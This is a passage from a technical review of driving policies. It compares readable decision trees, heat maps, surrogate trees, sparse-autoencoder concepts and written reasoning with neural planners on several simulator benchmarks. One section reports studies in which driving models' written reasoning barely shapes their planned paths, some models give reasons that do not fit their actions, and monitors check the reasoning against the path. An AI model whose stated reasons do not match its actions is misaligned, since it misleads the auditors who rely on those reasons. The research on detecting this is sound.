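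From these numbers, an expert can tell that the gap ahead matters about twice as much per metre as the left gap. Most heat maps show only the size of an influence, not its direction, so an expert reading one might not learn that a larger left gap favours the lane change. The numbers also hold only near this input. At a gap of 40 m, a closing speed of 7 m/s and a left gap of 12 m, one of the network's two units is off, and the effect of the left gap on the same comparison falls from 0.063 to 0.018.

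Unlike the tree, a heat map contains no general rule for lane changes. Qian and colleagues similarly criticize several ways of explaining game-playing networks, including heat maps. They say that either the methods don't produce a policy that people can interpret as a whole, or nobody has systematically tested how good the explanations are.

Some heat maps are also unreliable. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) cites a warning from Adebayo and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and found that some popular kinds of heat map hardly changed, because those maps were mostly picking out edges in the picture. A map that highlights a pedestrian may look convincing only because it picks out the pedestrian's outline, so it is best to treat it as a suggestion for a paired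 test.

### Surrogate trees and how closely they match

A surrogate tree gives the expert something to read, but it describes the network only as far as the two agree. Qian and colleagues measure this as fidelity, the share of situations in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action:

F = (number of situations with the same action) / (number of situations tested)

In Qian and colleagues' spacecraft-landing task, a tree chose the same action as one network in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of its score. A logistic regression agreed with that network less often, in 73.0% of situations, yet earned 198.4% of its score. Qian and colleagues therefore treat the score as their main measure and fidelity, the rate of agreement with the network, as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network, but it is less useful for someone who wants to understand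 it, because a surrogate that scores twice as well clearly follows a different policy.

Trees did much better in the video game Road Runner, earning 98.9% and 102.7% of the scores of two networks. A third network always took the same action, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly.

The problem in that last case could also arise in driving, where a car spends most of its time carrying on as before. If a neural policy carries on in 95% of situations, a tree that always carries on has 95% fidelity but leaves out every manoeuvre an auditor cares about. Researchers should at least report fidelity separately for lane changes and other rare actions.

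Disagreements between the surrogate and the network also add up over a drive. If they were independent from one decision to the next, a surrogate with 78% fidelity would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of matching the network's every action in a 30-second drive with one decision per second. Even at 98% fidelity, the chance would be about 55%.

One response is to describe the network in only a small range of situations. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds a tree by simulating the network's next moves many times from the current situation. At each step, the method groups the simulated runs by the action the network chooses, adding groups until the tree is close enough to the network or reaches a size limit. Each branch is a possible sequence of actions, with its probability. For driving, such a tree might show an 80% chance that the car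 will slow down twice and then move left.

The method needs a simulator that predicts other drivers well, and its tree is valid only from the situation where it starts. The expert also has to guess what causes each action, because the tree can include examples or averages of the situations that lead to it, but no threshold that separates them from the situations that lead to other actions. Mern and colleagues designed the method for people who approve a system's recommendations one at a time, such as security analysts, and it probably suits that task better than auditing a whole driving policy.

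### Concepts inside the network

A more ambitious approach is to look for meaningful quantities inside the network itself. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) does this for end-to-end driving models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a short list of concepts. In symbols,

x ≈ Dz,

where x is the activity of d neurons and each column of D is a pattern of activity that stands for one concept. There are more columns than neurons. The list z gives the strength of each concept, and training keeps most of its entries at zero.

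Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three concepts, with the pattern (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (0, 1) for a wet road and (0.7, 0.7) for brake lights ahead. Activity of (2.1, 2.1) could then mean brake lights at strength 3, or a pedestrian and a wet road at strength 2.1 each. The autoencoder favors explanations with fewer concepts, so it outputs brake lights. If there is actually a pedestrian on a wet road, the expert gets a readable but wrong answer. Real networks have far more neurons, which makes such ambiguity less likely, but favoring fewer concepts still relies on an assumption about how the network works.

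*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats these concepts as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. An expert who finds a "pedestrian" concept in a driving network can turn it down and see whether the car still slows for people. If the car no longer slows, the concept affects the driving, at least in those scenes. Otherwise, the network may also represent pedestrians in some other way, or the label may be wrong.

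For an end-to-end system, this kind of experiment gets closer to the cause of an action than most alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) notes that developers usually make such systems interpretable by adding extra outputs or written reasoning, but that neither identifies the internal features the planner uses to choose a path. For example, a screen that shows a detected cyclist doesn't prove that the planner took the cyclist into account. The paper examines whether sparse autoencoders also work on driving networks without a language model inside them, a question that earlier successes left open.

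*Driving the Wrong Way* starts from the usual view that single neurons are unreadable because each mixes several unrelated features. Recent work on language models casts some doubt on this. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Both findings are about language models and may not hold for networks trained on traffic. Even if they do, a reader who knows what each neuron stands for still has to work out how thousands of them combine into a lane change.

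### Written reasoning from driving models

Vision-language-action models write out reasons in ordinary language, which seems to make their account the most readable, but the first section described evidence that changing the meaning of this text moves the planned path only a little. How much the text can affect the path depends partly on how it reaches the planner. Of the four models that Manalu and colleagues tested, AutoVLA produces its path step by step as a continuation of its own text, while ORION's planner receives a separate internal summary instead of the words.

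Tests disagree somewhat on how much a model's reasoning affects its actions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a benchmark, VLADriveBench, that altered the reasoning of three models as they drove in the CARLA simulator. The reasoning shaped the actions of one model, Alpamayo 1.5, but was only a by-product in another, ORION. Manalu and colleagues included both models in their study and report a weak link overall. These results may be compatible, because Manalu and colleagues compared the change in the path with the effect of blanking the cameras. That effect is so large that a change could look small beside it and still turn gentle braking into acceleration.

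Manalu and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without different kinds of information. The models could still plan well without reasoning or even camera images, but planned worse without their text input. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning is a by-product. Manalu and colleagues correctly object that the study tests only whether learning to reason improves a model's planning, not whether a trained model follows the reasoning it has just written.

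Some models can plan a path without writing out their reasoning. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, present a language-model planner that can produce a path about 20 times a second without reasoning, or about 10 times a second with it. They state that the text is optional for predicting the path, and the planner skips it when time is short. This is sensible, since writing the text could delay braking. But time may well be short just before a crash, and an investigator would then have no reasoning to read.

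A model that answers questions about a scene well may not use that knowledge to drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the things in a scene by their effect on the car. At a junction, a green light is the reason the car keeps going. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and a van parked out of the way has no effect at all. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such scenes, for example whether the car would still have continued if the light had been red. It also has 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes.

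The best of 13 models got 70.6% of the questions right, and four did worse than chance, which is about 46% for this mix of yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Across the models, accuracy on the questions had no statistical relationship with accuracy on the paths. When a prompt described a change to the scene, the planned path often changed too much or barely changed.

With so few models, only a strong relationship would have shown up. Many of the altered scenes also required a path in the past, which Chembu and colleagues acknowledge is an odd task for a planner. A language model drafted the descriptions of cause and effect, and human reviewers made at least one correction to 46% of them. Still, an expert shouldn't take a good answer about a red light as evidence that the car will stop for one.

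Developers can try to make a model's stated reasoning match its driving. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking one against the other while the car is moving. This is difficult because the reasoning may be "yield to the cyclist" while the path is a list of coordinates, so the monitor also has to know where the cyclist is. Training can also help. Foutter and colleagues found that the models they trained purely for accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't fit the action. Rewarding consistency reduced path accuracy by about 5%, a fairly small loss, but it still doesn't guarantee that the reasons caused the path.

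### Looking for one missing check

The methods are easiest to compare on a single fault. The small tree does not check for vehicles behind, and an expert might suspect that a neural policy doesn't either.

| Method | What the expert does | What the expert can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a tree that drives the car | Looks for a test of the gap behind | If there is none, the policy ignores every vehicle behind |
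| Paired tests | Runs the scene with and without the van | Whether the van affects the action in that scene |
| Heat map | Checks whether the van's pixels stand out | Whether the van deserves a paired test |
| Surrogate tree | Looks for a test of the gap behind | Whether the surrogate has one; the network may differ |
| Concept analysis | Looks for a "vehicle behind" concept and turns it down | If the action changes, the network uses the concept in that scene |
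| Written reasoning | Checks whether the text mentions the van | Very little without a further test |

The tree's main advantage is that an expert can prove what it ignores. If a tree has no input for the gap behind, the expert knows without test drives that no vehicle there can affect it. If a network receives images from a rear camera, the van could make no difference in a hundred scenes and still matter in the next. An expert who can't find a "vehicle behind" concept in the network may have missed it. Engineers can prove that a network ignores vehicles behind only if it has no rear-facing input, or by using the formal methods described earlier, which currently struggle with some networks that process images.

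A tree's advantage is smaller when it does contain the check. Suppose the engineer adds a rule that the car must not move left if a vehicle is less than 20 m behind in the left lane. Anyone can read the rule, but somebody still has to test whether the rear sensors detect a dark van in heavy rain, and a neural policy would need the same tests. The distance measurement may also be out of date. If it is half a second old and the van is approaching at 10 m/s, the van is 5 m closer than measured, so the engineer has to set the limit at 25 m to keep a real distance of 20 m.

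## Whether readable policies drive as well as neural ones

Zeng and colleagues tested their trees against a neural policy and DiLu, which consults a language model for every decision. Each method drove in 20 random scenes in each of three motorway settings. The table gives the average time before the car crashed or the test ended.

| Lanes | Traffic density | ADRD's tree | DiLu | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
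| 4 | 2.00 | 25.15 s | 23.00 s | 10.90 s |
| 5 | 2.50 | 16.75 s | 16.00 s | 8.60 s |
| 6 | 3.00 | 13.55 s | 10.10 s | 5.50 s |

The tree lasted longest in every setting. DiLu was too slow to drive, but the tree and the neural policy were both fast enough. The tree was faster than the neural policy, but this makes no practical difference because the neural policy took only 0.0002 seconds per decision.

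Twenty drives is a small sample, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how much the times varied. If the times had a standard deviation of 8 seconds, which seems plausible, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 2.5 seconds. The tree's lead over DiLu, between 0.75 and 3.45 seconds, could then easily be due to chance, but its lead of at least 8 seconds over the neural policy almost certainly isn't.

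The neural policy was a weak baseline, though. It trained for only 90,000 steps, or 25 hours of simulated driving. Zeng and colleagues take its poor result as evidence of the limits of reinforcement learning, but one small network with so little training can't support such a general conclusion.

### A stronger network in the same simulator

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, report averages of 29.33, 27.88 and 24.38 seconds in highway-env tests that lasted at most 30 seconds. Their policy is a language model with 135 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained its last layer by reinforcement learning for 40,000 steps. The model receives a written description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lane. A separate planner then calculates the steering and acceleration, with constraints that keep the car a safe distance from nearby vehicles. Each decision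 takes about 0.03 seconds.

Several differences make it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the network. The third setting had five lanes instead of ADRD's six, and Shu and colleagues took ADRD's times from Zeng and colleagues' paper instead of running the trees themselves. More importantly, their planner can slow the car below 20 m/s, the lowest target speed available to ADRD. In one of their other tests, the car averaged 17.8 m/s. A tree that chose lanes for the same planner might also crash much less often, but neither group tried this.

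The same paper suggests that the neural policy in Zeng and colleagues' test was not unusually bad. Shu and colleagues tested several policies on a three-lane motorway, each on 100 drives of 60 seconds at low, medium and high traffic density. An ordinary network trained with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Zeng and colleagues used, completed 60% of the drives at low density, 12% at medium and 5% at high without a crash or other failure. A more elaborate network completed 94% at low density, mostly by following the car ahead and almost never changing lane, but 2% at high density. A rule-based controller completed 29%, 10% and 2%, and Shu and colleagues' own system completed 100%, 98% and 84%.

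ADRD's trees are also far from safe in absolute terms. Their 20 drives in the densest traffic lasted an average of 13.55 seconds. If these tests had the same 30-second limit, as Shu and colleagues indicate, at least 11 of the drives ended early.

### Small trees on small tasks

Paleja and colleagues made a broader comparison. They trained their ICCTs, trees whose paths usually end in short formulas, with reinforcement learning on six tasks and compared them with neural networks of three sizes. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, with the number of parameters in brackets. The column for fixed actions shows trees without formulas, which are closer to ADRD's.

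| Task | Best ICCT | ICCT with fixed actions | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 (13) | 984.0 (125) | 1,000 (79) |
| Landing a spacecraft | 300.5 (165) | 192.4 (157) | 298.5 (68,610) |
| Keeping to a curving lane | 476.6 (253) | 374.2 (61) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring road | 121.9 (125) | 120.5 (61) | 121.8 (151) |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,280.8 (269) | 1,271.7 (77) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
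| Figure-of-eight road | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,003.8 (61) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

Networks scored higher than ICCTs in lane keeping and on the figure-of-eight road, but both differences are within the normal variation between training runs. An ordinary tree with only 46 parameters, trained to imitate the largest network, scored 1,113.8 on the figure-of-eight road, slightly higher than the network.

On the multi-lane ring, Paleja and colleagues' best tree outperformed the best network by about 3%. They report a lead of up to 33%, but that figure compares the best tree with the average of all three networks, two of which did badly. Matching a network with a few hundred parameters is still a good result, and it agrees with their I-94 tests, where a four-leaf tree had the highest score.

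Replacing the formulas with fixed actions reduced the reward only slightly on the multi-lane ring, but by more than a fifth in lane keeping, which requires fine steering. This loss matters less for ADRD's trees because ADRD leaves fine steering to a low-level controller. A bigger difference is that reinforcement learning chose the ICCTs' thresholds, while a language model guesses ADRD's and revises them after crashes. The ICCT results show that a small tree can drive well, but a language model might not find such a tree.

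*Code Evolution for Control* used a language model, GPT-4o, to write policies for landing a spacecraft. A neural network trained with PPO earned an average reward of 214 and succeeded in 60% of landings. The best program, 59 lines long, averaged 143.6 but succeeded in 70%. The paper calls this better reliability on "safety-critical metrics", although success rate is its only such measure. With ten test landings per policy, the difference may be seven successes against six. The 70% also comes from a single long search. In shorter searches, repeated five times, the best of three methods averaged 40% success.

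The program may even have been the more dangerous of the two. Suppose successful landings, which need at least 200 points, earned 250 on average. For the overall averages to come out right, the program's failures must then have averaged about −105:

0.7 × 250 + 0.3 × (−105) ≈ 143.6

The network's failures must have averaged 160. A crash costs 100 points, so the program probably crashed when it failed, while the network may often have landed safely but clumsily. The figure of 250 is a guess, but the paper says that evolved programs tend to succeed decisively or fail completely. An average reward can hide a rare danger, as it did on I-94, and so can a success rate that counts crashes and clumsy landings alike as failures.

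### Rules and networks in recorded traffic

The nuPlan benchmark is a harder test. It recreates 15-second scenes from recordings of real traffic and scores a planner from 0 to 100 on safety, progress, comfort and whether it obeys traffic rules. In its reactive mode, most other vehicles adjust their speed using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. The planners discussed here receive a map and the exact positions of other road users.

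PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner published in 2023, won the nuPlan competition. As Ghosh and colleagues explain, it creates 15 candidate paths at each step by combining small sideways shifts from the lane centre with different speeds. It then scores each candidate, roughly as

(collision × staying on the road × minimum progress) × (weighted sum of the other qualities),

and follows the best one. The other qualities include time to collision, speed and comfort. Suppose a collision sets the first factor to 0. A fast, comfortable path that ends in a crash then scores 0, and a slower safe path wins. The formula closely follows nuPlan's own scoring, which gives the planner an advantage in this particular test.

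For some time, networks that imitated human drivers could not match PDM-Closed. In ordinary scenes with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92.12, while Flow Planner, an imitation network from 2025, scores 83.31. PDM-Closed does much worse in unusual scenes because it can't change lanes and plans its possible routes only once, at the start.

Ghosh and colleagues removed these limits in a new rule-based planner, RAD. It searches for routes at every step, considers neighbouring lanes and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. It also adds candidate paths taken from recorded human driving, so it isn't purely hand-written. LAD, from the same paper, is a neural network built on a language model and trained by imitation. RAD-LAD adds LAD's path to RAD's candidates and uses the rules to choose among them.

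Two other papers describe networks trained by reinforcement learning. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a "teacher" network with 5.7 million parameters. Its starting scenes and destinations came from recordings of human drivers, but it did not imitate them. It trained for 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which would amount to 330 years of simulated driving if every simulation ran in full. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a network of about 3.5 million parameters that learned by driving among copies of itself and rule-based traffic.

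All scores in this table are for reactive traffic. Val14 has 1,118 scenes of common types. Test14-hard has 272, selected because PDM-Closed does badly in them. InterPlan adds hazards such as construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers to 80 scenes.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 75.19 | 42 |
| RAD | Rules | 92.31 | 80.53 | 72 |
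| LAD | Imitation network | 78.40 | 70.77 | 40 |
| RAD-LAD | Rules and network | 92.35 | 81.36 | 74 |
| *TerraZero* | Reinforcement-learning network | 94.19 | – | 70.87 |
| *DriveZero* teacher | Reinforcement-learning network | 94.25 | 89.18 | – |

Rules therefore still beat imitation, but they no longer beat reinforcement learning in general. The two-point lead on Val14 is weak evidence, because differences in how researchers run the test can change a score by as much. For example, another network, CaRL, scores 93.12 in the DriveZero paper and 90.60 in the TerraZero paper. LAD gained four points on Val14 when Ghosh and colleagues replaced only the controller that follows its planned path. The teacher's lead of almost nine points over RAD on Test14-hard is more convincing.

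On InterPlan, the rules score about the same as the best network or slightly higher. *TerraZero* presents its network as the first fully learned policy to reach the top of this benchmark, but its comparison omits RAD, which scored about a point more. A single scene is worth up to 1.25 points, so the two are nearly tied. The network's training included randomly generated construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, while RAD has rules for getting around blocked roads.

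*TerraZero* also argues that rule-based planners suited to ordinary traffic do badly in unusual scenes, and that those suited to unusual scenes do badly in ordinary traffic. In its example, increasing the number of candidate paths from 15 to 60 in SPDM, a variant of PDM-Closed, raised the InterPlan score from 42.00 to 63.66 but lowered the Val14 score from 92.28 to 91.60. That drop is small, though, and RAD did well on both tests with the same rules.

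Comparing any of these planners with a person is harder. Ghosh and colleagues give human drivers a score of 85.96 on Test14-hard and conclude that RAD closes most of the gap. According to *DriveZero*, that score comes from replaying the human's recorded drive while all the other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements. RAD's 80.53 was measured in reactive traffic, where the same recording scores only 68.80 because it can't respond when other cars behave differently. Neither human score shows how well a person would have driven in the simulator.

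### Exact positions and sensor data

Bench2Drive is a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator that covers 44 kinds of traffic situation. Huang and colleagues list these results for one version of it:

| Driver | Type | Input | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules | True scene state | 97.02 | 92.27% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement-learning network | True scene state | 91.85 | 85.41% |
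| AutoMoT | Network | Cameras and lidar | 89.68 | 75.45% |
| AutoMoT in ROSE-Drive | Network and code | Cameras and lidar | 97.71 | 92.73% |

PDM-Lite gets the true scene state from the simulator, so it never misses a pedestrian or misjudges a gap, and its rules only have to handle the driving. Its lead over AutoMoT therefore doesn't show that rules drive better than networks. Researchers use PDM-Lite mainly to produce example drives for training other systems, including the perception network and the vision-language model in ROSE-Drive. The comparison with Think2Drive is fairer because both use the true state. The rules win that comparison, unlike on nuPlan, but a more recent network with as much training as the DriveZero teacher might reverse this result too.

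ROSE-Drive, which combines a neural network with code, completed one more route than PDM-Lite even though it relied on sensor data. Some of these routes had been used to develop ROSE-Drive, so a better test is how its first version performed on 220 new routes, before any further changes. On those routes, adding the code raised the driving score of the network AutoMoT from 84.3 to 95.1. The score of a second network, SimLingo, rose from 86.6 to 92.7, although it also gained lidar. An expert system with access to the true state scored 95.59 on the same routes.

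Huang and colleagues also tried replacing AutoMoT with a rule-based search for a path, keeping the same sensors, perception software and manoeuvre code. On the 62 routes from the safety-filter test described earlier, this version succeeded on 27, compared with 39 for AutoMoT alone. Those routes included some that AutoMoT drove badly, which should have favoured the search. But the researchers had developed the rest of the system around AutoMoT, and a better search might do much better. Still, the result suggests that imperfect inputs may worsen rule-based driving more than neural driving.

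*DriveZero* gives an estimate of how much exact positions help a network. Its final system uses only cameras and learned by imitating the teacher, which has the true state. On NAVSIM, another benchmark made from real recordings, the teacher scored 95.8 and the camera system 94.8. On a harder version, they scored 55.6 and 51.5. Extra simulated training data raised the camera system's scores to 95.3 and 57.1, both higher than PDM-Closed's scores with the true state (89.1 and 56.6). These tests don't feed the car's actions back into a continuous drive, so small perception errors have less chance to build up than they would on the road.

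### The size of the rules

The success of rule-based planners is weak evidence that small readable trees can drive well, because RAD and PDM-Closed are not small trees. To predict PDM-Closed's next action, a person would have to simulate and score 15 paths. RAD has more candidate paths, some of them from recorded drives. Each scoring rule is easy to understand, but nobody could work out by hand which path the planner will choose.

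Simpler rules do worse on these tests. IDM, the car-following formula, can also serve as a planner, and a person could work out its acceleration with a calculator. It scores 77.33 on Val14, 62.26 on Test14-hard and 31 on InterPlan. These scores are close to those of PlanTF, an imitation network (76.95, 61.61 and 32), but far below RAD's. Most of the improvement on Val14 came from adding PDM-Closed's simulated candidates, and most of the improvement on InterPlan came from RAD's extra routes and exceptions. These additions also make the planners hard to trace. ADRD's trees may fall between IDM and RAD, but Zeng and colleagues tested them only in highway-env.

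Rules can still help engineers when the whole planner is too complicated to follow. Ghosh and colleagues point to a line in PDM-Closed's published code that creates new routes only at the first step, below a to-do comment about finding other conditions for replanning. An engineer who wonders why the car stays behind an obstacle can find that line and change it. Engineers would probably have to retrain a network with the same weakness, because it would have no such line to change.

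A small tree could also make only the top-level decision and leave the path to other software. Huang and colleagues tested a similar setup by replacing the vision-language model that proposes driving tasks with decision trees trained on PDM-Lite's drives. The system succeeded on 50 of the 62 routes, ten fewer than with the vision-language model but 11 more than AutoMoT alone. They don't say how large the trees were.
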